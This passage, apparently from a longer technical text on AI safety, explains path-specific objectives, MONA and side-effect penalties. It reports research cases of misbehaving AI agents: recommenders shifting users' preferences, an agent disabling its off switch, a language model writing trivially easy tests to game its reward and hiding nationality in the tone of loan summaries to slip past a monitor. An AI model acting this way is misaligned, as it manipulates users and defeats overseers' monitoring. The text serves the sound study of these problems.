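An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. In Ward and colleagues' sense, it intends the person to be in the river, because it would have no reason to barge if the person were going to fall in anyway.

Now suppose the agent has a path-specific objective with a fixed state. While the person is on the path, the agent scores every plan as though they will stay there. Barging and then taking the short way scores 0, because in this calculation the short way is still blocked. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it.

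If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the fixed value changes to "river" at the agent's next decision. The short way is now worth 10, so the agent takes it. An agent forbidden to benefit from an empty path would needlessly go the long way.

The experiment also includes an agent that has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it occasionally barges the person into the river without choosing to. Farquhar and colleagues judge the results by a second total, the "oracle" reward, which includes a penalty of 11 for barging. This reward represents what the designers really want, and none of the agents has access to it.

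| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random errors | Takes the long way unless the person is in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent with random errors earns more than 1 on average because an accidental shove opens the short way. The designers might accept this because, after an accident, the oracle reward already includes the penalty of 11. Taking the short way then brings the total to −1, compared with −10 for the long way.

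The example is less reassuring about the person in the river, because the agent has no reason to pull them out, even if it could, or to take extra care not to bump into them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for barging would have been an easier solution in this grid. Their method is meant for variables too subtle to write such a penalty for.

### Hidden incentives in recommenders

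People's preferences are a better example of a subtle variable. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. For example, a news site can predict clicks more accurately by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

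Krueger and colleagues distinguish between the presence of an incentive and its effect on a learner. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it were absent, perhaps because the learning algorithm uses only immediate results. The danger is that an apparently harmless change to the training method could reveal the incentive.

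They demonstrate this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step but reduces the next step's reward by one point. A myopic agent, which considers only its immediate reward, should therefore always defect. This is the desired behaviour here, because cooperating represents manipulating the future.

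A simple myopic algorithm learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although the reward hadn't changed and each learner was still myopic. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too, so it tends to have a high score when the algorithm chooses which learners to copy. Even without a population, 10 of 30 myopic Q-learning agents mostly cooperated under particular starting conditions.

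The proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices reward, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the sacrifice no longer improves its own chances of being copied. In the prisoner's dilemma and a similar prediction task, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level without population-based training.

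The simulated recommender has ten types of users and ten types of articles. Each user type $x$ has a loyalty $g_x$, which determines how often such users visit, and an interest $W_{x,y}$ in each type of article $y$. When the recommender puts article type $y$ at the top of the page for a user of type $x$, the two change as follows:

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + \alpha_1 W_{x,y}, \qquad W_{x,y} \leftarrow W_{x,y} + \alpha_2,$$

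with $\alpha_1 = 0.03$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.003$. The simulation then rescales that user type's interests so that their overall size stays the same. Users come back more often if they like what they see, and they become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. The second rule is a crude model of the illusory truth effect, which is people's tendency to believe a claim more after seeing it repeatedly.

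Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of users more quickly. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly good before selection can favour manipulation. Context swapping didn't help in this experiment. The copies of the environment become less alike as their users change, so a recommender that suits one copy may not suit the next.

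### What happened to the users' preferences

Farquhar and colleagues treat the interests $W$ as delicate state and the loyalties $g$ as robust state. They assume a recommender may build loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to change what people like.

Their version has 20 copies of the environment and runs for 2,000 steps. Each recommender learns to predict clicks by ordinary gradient descent, and population-based training copies the best ones every ten steps. The path-specific objective applies to the score that decides which recommenders to copy. An ordinary score counts clicks from users as they are now, so a recommender can score well by making its users more predictable. The path-specific score measures how well the recommender would do if its users' preferences had developed without its influence.

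They tried all three ways of estimating those preferences. The fixed-state method uses the preferences from the start of the run. The policy baseline simulates how preferences would have changed if the recommender had shown articles at random. The state baseline assumes that each user type's preference for its favourite topic grows slightly at every step.

Over 100 random seeds, all three methods reduced the drift in preferences compared with ordinary population-based training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same. Loyalty changed as much as before, as intended, because the designers hadn't protected it. The extra calculations added less than 15% to the training time.

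Context swapping looked effective at first because it slowed learning, and a recommender that hasn't learned much causes less drift. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences drifted more. Farquhar and colleagues describe context swapping as a restricted form of the policy baseline with two faults. Each learner eventually returns to the copies it has already influenced, so the incentive weakens but doesn't disappear. The copies also diverge instead of being reset to the starting point of each new decision.

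### Drift without an incentive

The path-specific recommenders still changed their users' interests. Some drift occurred even under a random policy, which can't have incentives. This follows from the rule that users become more interested in whatever they see. Showing somebody the same topic repeatedly speeds up the drift, and any accurate recommender will do this because it has learned which topic they like.

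Users' preferences in this simulation are therefore not stable, and removing the incentive to manipulate them doesn't make them safe. The path-specific objective removes only the extra drift that comes from selecting recommenders for their influence, so making good recommendations still causes preferences to drift.

This result doesn't show that real people's preferences are unstable, because Krueger and colleagues built the instability into the simulation. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesise that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since most people can think critically while being pulled in many directions. Evidence that a variable is stable is always limited to the ordinary behaviours somebody has tried, and a single counterexample can show that it is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues add that several earlier proposals, including context swapping and decoupled approval, implicitly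 rely on stability.

There are reasons to doubt that recommender systems leave users' preferences unchanged. Many recommendation algorithms assume that preferences never change, and *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models how these algorithms can still influence users whose preferences do change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) object directly to the assumption that preferences are stable. They cite earlier simulations in which recommenders that couldn't reason about manipulation still influenced users in systematically undesirable ways.

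In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point. A myopic recommender did the same less strongly, while under random recommendations preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. The researchers rated each recommender partly by how engaging its choices would have been to users whose preferences had developed "safely", for instance under random recommendations. The long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for shifting preferences.

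These users were simulated too, and Carroll and colleagues note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. Unlike indifference, their penalty discourages any change outside a short list of safe ones, including changes that users might welcome.

An unstable variable is especially dangerous when the actions that earn high reward also happen to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a case where the content a user would find most interesting, given their present views, is also the content that would radicalise them. An agent could then systematically radicalise people without using their radicalisation as a means to anything.

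### What designers need to know

Applying a path-specific objective requires a causal graph. In the simulation, Farquhar and colleagues knew every arrow because they had the environment's equations. In the real world, designers would have to decide how to distinguish a user's "preferences" from their mood, habits or beliefs. If they leave out an arrow from the agent's action to the delicate state, their estimate of $Z_{\bar a}$ may still depend on that action.

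Even with the right graph, designers usually can't identify the effect the agent is supposed to maximise from experiments. Suppose today's recommendations make a user visit more often. The extra visits bring more clicks, which should count towards the agent's objective, but they also change the user's tastes, and clicks gained that way shouldn't count. To separate the two effects, the designers need to know how much the user would click if they visited more often but had the tastes they would have developed by visiting less, and they can't observe the same person in both conditions in any experiment.

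The difficulty disappears for effects that take only one step. In a simulator, designers can answer the question by rerunning the same user with any variable changed. In other cases, they need further assumptions about how the counterfactuals relate to each other, and sometimes these assumptions give only upper and lower limits.

Even with a poor estimate, the agent has no incentive to control the delicate state, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. But the agent may do its job badly, because it serves the users as estimated rather than the actual users. It may also cause harm without intending to, as in the earlier example with political posts as the default.

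Designers must also be able to observe the delicate state, at least in part, but nobody can observe a preference directly. Carroll and colleagues propose inferring preferences from past behaviour. They train a neural network on what a recommender showed users and what those users chose. The network produces a probability distribution over each user's current preferences. They can then simulate how those preferences would change under a new recommender. In their tests, this worked almost as well as knowing the true rules by which preferences change.

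The method assumes that designers know how people choose between items, given their preferences. It also has to predict the effects of recommenders that differ from those in the data. An inferred preference is a stand-in for the real one, so a mistake in inferring it could lead the designers to protect an aliased variable.

Finally, someone must decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. People can easily disagree about it, as the two papers on the simulated recommender do. Krueger and colleagues count changing the mix of users as cheating, just like changing users' interests. Farquhar and colleagues class loyalty as robust, so their agent can still improve its results by attracting predictable users and losing the rest. Someone worried about compulsive social media use might want to protect loyalty first.

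### Deception and teaching

The method can also remove influence that designers want to keep. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applied the method to two small games in which one agent can mislead another.

In the first game, a signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat. An opponent sees this move, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Its best policy is always to defend, because the opponent then takes it to be strong and doesn't attack. A weak signaller earns 2 points this way, but only 1 if it retreats and is attacked.

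Sahbane and colleagues removed the arrow from the signaller's move to the opponent's decision during training. The signaller then had an incentive only to earn the point for the right move, so it learned the honest policy of retreating when weak.

In the second game, the other player bets on a hidden number from 0 to 2, and the signaller tells them what it is. Usually the signaller scores when the bet is right, but one time in ten it does better if the bet is wrong. The signaller can affect its reward only through the other player's decision. Excluding that path from its objective removes both the incentive to lie and the incentive to tell the truth, so every policy is equally good and the signaller learns nothing.

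Sahbane and colleagues compare this with shielding, where a monitor checks each new policy for deception and keeps a known honest one if the check fails. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, but it needs an honest policy to start from, and their monitor tests every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games. The second game is small, but it matters for the future of path-specific objectives because a tutor or an adviser can help people only by changing what they believe, so designers can't make it indifferent to those beliefs as a whole.

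### Indifference to future rewards

A more recent method avoids having to pick out the delicate state. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make an agent indifferent to everything that happens after its current step. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent chooses the action with the highest sum of present and future rewards. A MONA agent in state $s$ chooses the action $a$ that maximises

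$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still act on long-term plans, but only if the overseer expects them to work. Using the same graphical test as for path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards.

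The MONA paper trained language models on two tasks with two steps each. In one, the model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write correct but very easy tests, followed by bad code. With MONA, the model got less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests not seen in training.

In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the training data, the right decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and based its decision on the tone. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch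 this. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its results.

The overseer has to judge the plan without seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a version in which a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision and the outcome served as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model responded to it. Selection could cause a similar failure. Krueger and colleagues' myopic agents became far-sighted when population-based training copied the highest scorers, so a developer who kept the MONA models that scored highest over whole tasks might bring the incentive back.

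MONA doesn't require a graph of users' minds or a decision about which variables are delicate, but it gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention, for example, a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that experts thought was a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because they expect better monitoring to be enough. MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is.

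## The broken vase: why indifference does not prevent side effects

An agent that is indifferent to a variable has no reason to change it or to avoid changing it. This matters most for side effects, which by definition are neither the agent's goal nor a means to it. Two cases illustrate this. The first uses invented numbers, and the second is the barging example from the previous section.

A robot can take a short route, which gives a reward of 10 and breaks a vase, or a long route, which gives a reward of 9. Breaking the vase does not help the robot, which would get 10 on the short route even if the vase were unbreakable. If the designers try to protect the vase with a path-specific objective, the robot scores both routes as though the vase stayed whole. The scores are still 10 and 9, so it takes the short route and breaks the vase. A penalty of more than 1 for breaking the vase would make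 the robot take the long route.

In the barging example, the agent can push a person into the river and get ice cream worth 10, or go the long way and get 1. To prevent the push, a penalty has to exceed 9. If the ice cream were worth 1,000, the penalty would have to exceed 999, so the designers need to know how much the agent could gain before they set the penalty. An agent that is indifferent to the person's position scores the push at 0 however much the ice cream is worth, because in its calculation the person never leaves the path.

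| | Ordinary agent | Indifferent agent | Agent with a penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase (short route 10, long route 9) | Breaks the vase | Breaks the vase | Goes the long way |
| Person on the path (push 10, long way 1) | Pushes | Goes the long way | Pushes |

Indifference removes harm that the agent would use as a means, however much the agent would gain from it. A penalty also covers harm that the agent causes as a side effect, but only if the penalty is larger than what the agent gains from the action. Designers could combine the two by making an agent indifferent to the person's position and penalizing it for broken vases. They can't use both on the same variable, because a penalty gives the agent a reason to influence the variable it depends on.

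### Incentives for impact

The broken vase is an example of what Carey calls an impact incentive. The definition compares the agent's optimal policies with a baseline policy $\pi'$, such as standing still. There is an impact incentive on a variable $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(W^{\pi},W^{\pi'}\right)\right] > c.$$

Here $W^{\pi}$ is the value of $W$ under the policy $\pi$, $\delta$ measures the distance between two values, and $c$ is a threshold above zero. Both values use the same background chance factors. In the vase example, the only optimal policy takes the short route. If the distance between a whole vase and a broken one is 1, the left-hand side is 1, and there is an impact incentive for any threshold below 1.

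The graphical test is looser than the one for an instrumental control incentive. A graph admits an impact incentive on $W$ if directed paths lead from the decision to both $W$ and the utility. The paths don't have to meet. The robot's route affects both the vase and the robot's arrival time, but only the arrival time affects its reward. No path to the reward runs through the vase, so a path-specific objective has nothing to remove.

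A penalty adds an arrow to the graph from the vase to the agent's utility. The agent now maximises $U - \lambda\,\delta(w,w')$, where $w'$ is the baseline value of the variable and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. This gives it an instrumental control incentive on the vase, so it will try to keep the vase close to its baseline value. Designers want this for a vase, but whether they want it for other variables depends on the baseline.

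Whether a harm counts as a means or a side effect can also depend on how much of the system one calls the agent, as in the earlier example of the actor and the critic. In Carey's version, influencing the environment is a means to reward if the agent is a whole Q-learning system, but a side effect if the agent is only the part that picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The system does the same thing in both cases. A designer who finds no instrumental control incentive in a diagram may therefore have reclassified the harm without reducing it.

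### Choosing a baseline

An impact measure needs a baseline and a way to measure how far the world has moved from it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat these as separate choices. At each step, their agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after the agent's action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the deviation between them, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

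The method penalizes irreversible changes instead of forbidding them because some tasks require them. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so an agent with a strict rule could never make one, however large the reward. With a suitable $\beta$, the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds a robot saves by walking through a vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

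The simplest baseline is the starting state. Amodei and colleagues had predicted that an agent with this baseline would resist changes made by others, and Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid to test it. A conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three penalties they tried led the agent to remove the dish. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the world can't return to any state in which the dish is full, and the agent is penalised for that loss although it didn't cause it.

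An *inaction* baseline avoids this interference. It is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting the customer eat it.

The inaction baseline causes a different failure, called offsetting. In another grid, a vase is on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. Under several of the penalties, the agent takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward, and then puts it back so that it breaks. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which Eliezer Yudkowsky contributed, describes a more serious version, in which an AI cures cancer and then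 keeps the number of deaths per year where it would have been without the cure.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore use a *stepwise inaction* baseline, which they take from Alexander Turner and colleagues. This baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on only its most recent step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, on the same step that it receives the reward. On the next step, the rescued vase is already part of the baseline, so the agent would gain nothing by putting it back.

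But this baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. The vase is still whole one step later, so a direct comparison shows no damage. By the time it breaks, the vase is on the belt in the baseline too, so the comparison still shows no difference. To detect delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. The vase breaks in the first simulation but not in the second, so the agent receives the penalty for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt.

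Doing nothing is also not always harmless. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot that stops while carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but a baseline like that is hard to define for every task. Path-specific objectives have the same difficulty with their default action.

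Arbital describes a problem that arises when two AIs share a task and each would take over if the other stopped. Each calculates that if it did nothing, the other would do nearly all the same work, so it counts its own impact as close to zero, although together they may change a great deal. An agent could even build its own backup first and then act with little penalty.

### Measuring the change

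Once designers have a baseline, they need a number for how far the world is from it. One candidate is *unreachability*:

$$d_{UR}(s_t;s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t;s'_t).$$

$R(x;y)$ is the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. In the simplest version, it is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from $x$ to $y$. A discounted version gives a lower value the longer the agent takes to reach $y$, so it also counts changes the agent could reverse with some effort.

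This measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. After the agent breaks one vase, breaking another 99 adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a box that blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where nobody can get it out, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. Neither choice allows an exact return to the baseline, so both get the maximum penalty, and the agent pushes the box into the corner because that path is shorter.

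*Relative reachability* looks at every state instead of only the baseline state:

$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s} \max\{0,\; R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s)\}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over all of them. The measure averages how much harder each state is to reach than it would have been from the baseline. If pushing the box into the corner puts 40 of 100 states out of reach and pushing it to the right puts 5 out of reach, the deviations are 0.40 and 0.05, whereas unreachability would give 1 for both.

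Turner and colleagues generalise this in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Their method, known as AUP, considers how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, each with its own reward function. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward that the agent could expect under the $i$-th of these functions if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did its best. If $a_0$ is the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

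$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)\bigr|,$$

and the agent maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}.$$

The scale can be the sum of the $Q_i(s,a_0)$, which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the extra reward functions.

In an invented example, the robot with the two routes has three extra goals: moving the vase to the kitchen, standing by the window and sorting cups. If it does nothing, it could earn 8, 5 and 7 from them. Breaking the vase reduces the first figure to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so the penalty is 8, the scale is 20, and the ratio is 0.4. If the long route has no penalty, the robot spares the vase when $0.4\lambda$ is more than 1, or when $\lambda$ is above 2.5.

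The argument for AUP is that designers can expect to correct a badly chosen reward function later. A correction is useless if the agent has already made the right goal unattainable, so the agent should preserve its ability to pursue other goals. The designers don't know which goal will turn out to be the right one, but *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that this mattered less than one might expect. In the grids tested, agents were careful and effective even when the extra reward functions were random and so contained no information about the correct one.

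Krakovna and colleagues tested the three measures with each baseline, using simple Q-learning agents. The table shows whether the agents behaved as intended under some of these combinations.

| Measure | Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Leaves the vase off the belt | Pushes the box the safe way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
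| Relative reachability, discounted | Inaction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unreachability passes the sushi test in the first row only because the agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does. The penalty is therefore always at its maximum and doesn't affect how the agent treats the dish.

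These results come from favourable conditions. For every penalty and every grid, the experimenters tried eight values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best performance score, which included side effects and was hidden from the agent. In a real application, designers with such a score could simply use it as the reward. The experiments also used a perfect simulator to determine what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and calculated reachability between all pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues say that calculating reachability for all pairs is not feasible beyond small grids, and suggest using a representative sample of states.

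Another test used a grid with an off switch, which the agent can disable so that it reaches its goal before the run ends. With an inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only decreases in what it could reach or achieve, but left it alone when the penalty counted increases too. An agent that is still running can reach more than one that has been off for some time, and a penalty on decreases ignores that gain. However, counting gains also makes the agent more reluctant to improve anything.

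### Penalties for language-model agents

AUP requires the value of every action under every extra reward function, which nobody can calculate for a language model that edits software. It also gives designers no principled way to choose $\lambda$. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to address both problems. Several overseers, which may be smaller models or simple rules, score each action the agent proposes. The penalty is the sum of the differences between these scores and the scores for a cautious default action, such as doing nothing. The overseers can use different standards for what is good, as long as their scores change when an action departs from the default.

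The weight $\lambda$ then changes as the agent works:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate of bad outcomes that the designers will accept, $\ell_t$ is the loss from the latest action, between 0 and 1, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. If $\alpha$ is 5% and $\eta$ is 1, a fully bad outcome raises $\lambda$ by 0.95 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.05. So 19 harmless actions cancel one fully bad one, which is a rate of one in 20, or 5%. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss can't exceed $\alpha$, as long as the agent is safe whenever $\lambda$ is high enough.

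They tested this on a modified version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that records unethical behaviour. In the first test, weak overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. In the second, the agent committed far fewer ethical violations without losing reward. In both tests, the rates of bad outcomes were close to the chosen targets.

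This is evidence that an AUP-style penalty can work on systems much more complex than gridworld agents, but neither test isolates side effects. If an agent is built to cause harm, the harm is intended and so is not a side effect. A violation in a game may be either a means to a higher score or a by-product of pursuing one. The method also assumes that someone observes the loss after each action. If an agent deletes a file that nobody misses for a month, $\lambda$ falls as though the deletion had been harmless.

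### Penalising changes in people's preferences

Carroll and colleagues' penalty for shifting users' preferences, described in the previous section, applies the idea of an impact measure to people. The penalty makes preferences part of the recommender's objective, while a path-specific objective would remove the recommender's gain from influencing them.

Changing one number in the political posts example shows the difference. The indifferent recommender chose apolitical posts, which get 6 clicks, because political posts would have got only 4 from a user whose opinions stayed moderate. If that 4 were an 8, the indifferent recommender would show political posts, and the user's opinions would harden as a side effect. Political posts actually get 10 clicks, so a penalty of more than 4 clicks for hardened opinions would bring them below 6, and the recommender would choose apolitical posts in both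 versions.

The penalty also gives the recommender a reason to manage what people think, which Carey argues is sometimes appropriate. If politically motivated creators are drawing users into extremism, designers may want the recommender to counter this by suppressing such content, and an impact measure gives it the incentive to do so. But users' preferences may also change because they discover new interests. Designers who welcome this, but don't want the recommender to manipulate anyone, should use a path-specific objective.

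The choice of baseline also matters here. Suppose the baseline is the opinions the user would have had if the recommender had shown only inert posts, and the same creators also reach the user through television. Their influence through television is part of the baseline, so the objective would penalize the recommender for counteracting it. To make the recommender resist extremism from every source, the designers would have to specify the opinions they want users to have, which Farquhar and colleagues called an unenviable task.

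An impact measure on opinions also requires knowing what the same user would have thought under different recommendations. To avoid this, Carey suggests comparing the distribution of opinions under the recommender with the distribution under the baseline policy, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. An experiment can measure both distributions by showing the two kinds of recommendations to different groups of users. However, this simplification loses information about how individual users change. If the recommender turned half of its moderate users into extremists and the same number of extremists into moderates, the distribution would stay the same and the penalty would be zero.

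### Which changes count

All of these measures depend on how designers describe the world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is always changing if the description includes the angle of its blades, but constant if the description includes only that the fan is on. An agent penalized for changes will treat the same fan differently depending on which description it uses.

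Arbital argues that how to divide the world into variables, and which ones an agent should avoid changing for the worse, depend on human values. These values are too complicated to write down in full, so a list of important variables will leave some out. An AI that gains new abilities may also start to affect things that nobody thought to list. Low impact is appealing because an agent could try to change fewer things in general, without needing to know which of them matter. Arbital expresses the hope that this has a simpler core than avoiding bad effects.

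That core is hard to find. Every action slightly influences everything that comes later, so if the penalty counts the variables an agent affects, it will be the same for every action and won't change what the agent does. Measuring the size of the changes doesn't solve this in a chaotic system such as the weather. Any action will eventually rearrange the atmosphere, so the agent might as well rearrange it to suit its goal. In these cases, a penalty could work while the agent has a crude model of the world and fail once the model improves.

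Even with a good measure of the size of an AI's impact, we would still have to decide which consequences to allow. If we ask an AI to paint all cars pink, we expect people to notice, and we don't want it to interfere with their eyesight to keep its impact low. Exempting everything that follows from the cars being pink would solve this, but it would also exempt the spread of the paint if the paint consisted of tiny machines that copy themselves. We can easily say that people noticing is acceptable and the machines spreading isn't, but that relies on the value judgements that low impact was supposed to make unnecessary.

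Amodei and colleagues consider an information-theoretic measure that has similar problems. Empowerment measures how much control an agent's actions give it over future states, and penalising it might keep a cleaning robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if the robot never intends to spill it. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses provides only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can either press it or not. A person who writes down everything the agent does gives it as much empowerment as possible, with hardly any impact. The penalty might also lead the agent to destroy a vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

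The best reply to Arbital's argument is the result with random reward functions. The agents avoided damage even though those functions contained no information about what people value, which suggests that some of what we mean by low impact doesn't depend on our values. However, the functions were defined over grids that contained little besides the objects of interest. In a real office, a random function would be as likely to concern the arrangement of dust as the condition of a vase, and a cleaning robot has to disturb the dust. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care much more about reaching some states than others, and suggest learning weights for the states from human feedback. That would probably make the measure more useful, but it would also make the measure depend on what people value, which is Arbital's point.

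Another reply is to accept that designers must make a list, and to choose one that fails safely. *Worrying about the Vase* (Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2018) proposes listing the changes that an agent may make and penalising all others. The agent estimates how likely each object is to be of each kind, and is penalised when its actions shift these probabilities in a way that is not on the list. The designers can create the list from videos of acceptable changes. If they omit a harmless change, the agent misses an opportunity but causes no damage. In 100 randomly generated grids, an ordinary Q-learning agent broke more than 80 vases, while the agent with the list broke none at moderate levels of sensor noise.

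The method still relies on a particular way of dividing the world into objects. An agent that wipes a hard drive with a magnet incurs no penalty, because the drive is still a drive. An agent that must not break up a tiled floor may come to see the floor as separate tiles, which it can then remove without penalty. The agents are also "clingy", TurnTrout's word for agents that avoid making changes and also prevent other people from making them. If the penalty is large enough, the easiest way to avoid it may be to lock up everything that could change.

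Designers would also need to extend the list over time, and TurnTrout suggests that the agent could propose additions for people to approve. This gives the agent a reason to influence those people, since each approval removes a penalty. TurnTrout therefore suggests making the agent indifferent to whether they approve. Indifference is needed here, though not for the vase, because the agent would gain from changing a person's decision.

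## Protecting the wrong variable: an example from online games

Designers can make an agent indifferent to a variable only if they can separate that variable from everything else the agent affects. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) uses a mobile game to show how this separation can fail. The paper responds to a proposal by Carey and colleagues for the recommender that changes its users' opinions. Under the proposal, designers reward the recommender for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks, so changing those opinions should earn it nothing. This path-specific objective fixes the protected variable at its starting value.

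In the game, a system chooses an opponent for each new player, and its reward is the amount the player then spends on weapons. It can raise that amount by choosing a skilled opponent with an expensive weapon. The player loses, decides that the weapon was the reason, and buys one. Armstrong and Gorman cite a patent for such a system.

Let $\pi$ be the choice of opponent, $R_0$ the player's ranking of the weapons before the match, $R$ the ranking after it, and $U$ the amount spent. The path $\pi \to R \to U$ admits an instrumental control incentive on the ranking, so the designers make $R$ the protected variable. The system learns from past matches how spending depends on the opponent and the ranking. It then scores each opponent as though the ranking had stayed the same:

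$$P(U^c=u\mid \pi=p,\,R_0=r_0) := P(U=u\mid \pi=p,\,R=r_0).$$

Here $U^c$ is the counterfactual spending, which the system maximises instead of $U$.

The formula replaces the ranking and leaves everything else as it is after the match, but the designers haven't specified what "everything else" includes. A match might also change the player's skill, $K$. Armstrong and Gorman assume for simplicity that the match affects spending only through ranking and skill, so the system has to predict spending for each combination of the two.

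### Two swords

The player can buy a wooden spoon, a longsword, or a Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword of Doom. The spoon is a poor weapon. The two swords are equally good, and the player knows this at the start, but the flaming sword has impressive lights and sounds and costs more, say 20 dollars instead of 5.

A player who loses to a longsword keeps the original ranking and buys a longsword for 5. A player who loses to the flaming sword overrates it and pays 20 for it, so an ordinary system chooses the opponent with the flaming sword. The player learns from either match that a sword is useful, so the player's skill is the same either way.

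Once the designers protect the ranking, the system has to predict what a player would buy after learning that swords are useful but still thinking the two swords are equally good. The system has data on many such players, because this is what everyone who loses to a longsword believes. They buy the cheaper sword, so both opponents score 5 and the system has no reason to prefer the one with the flaming sword.

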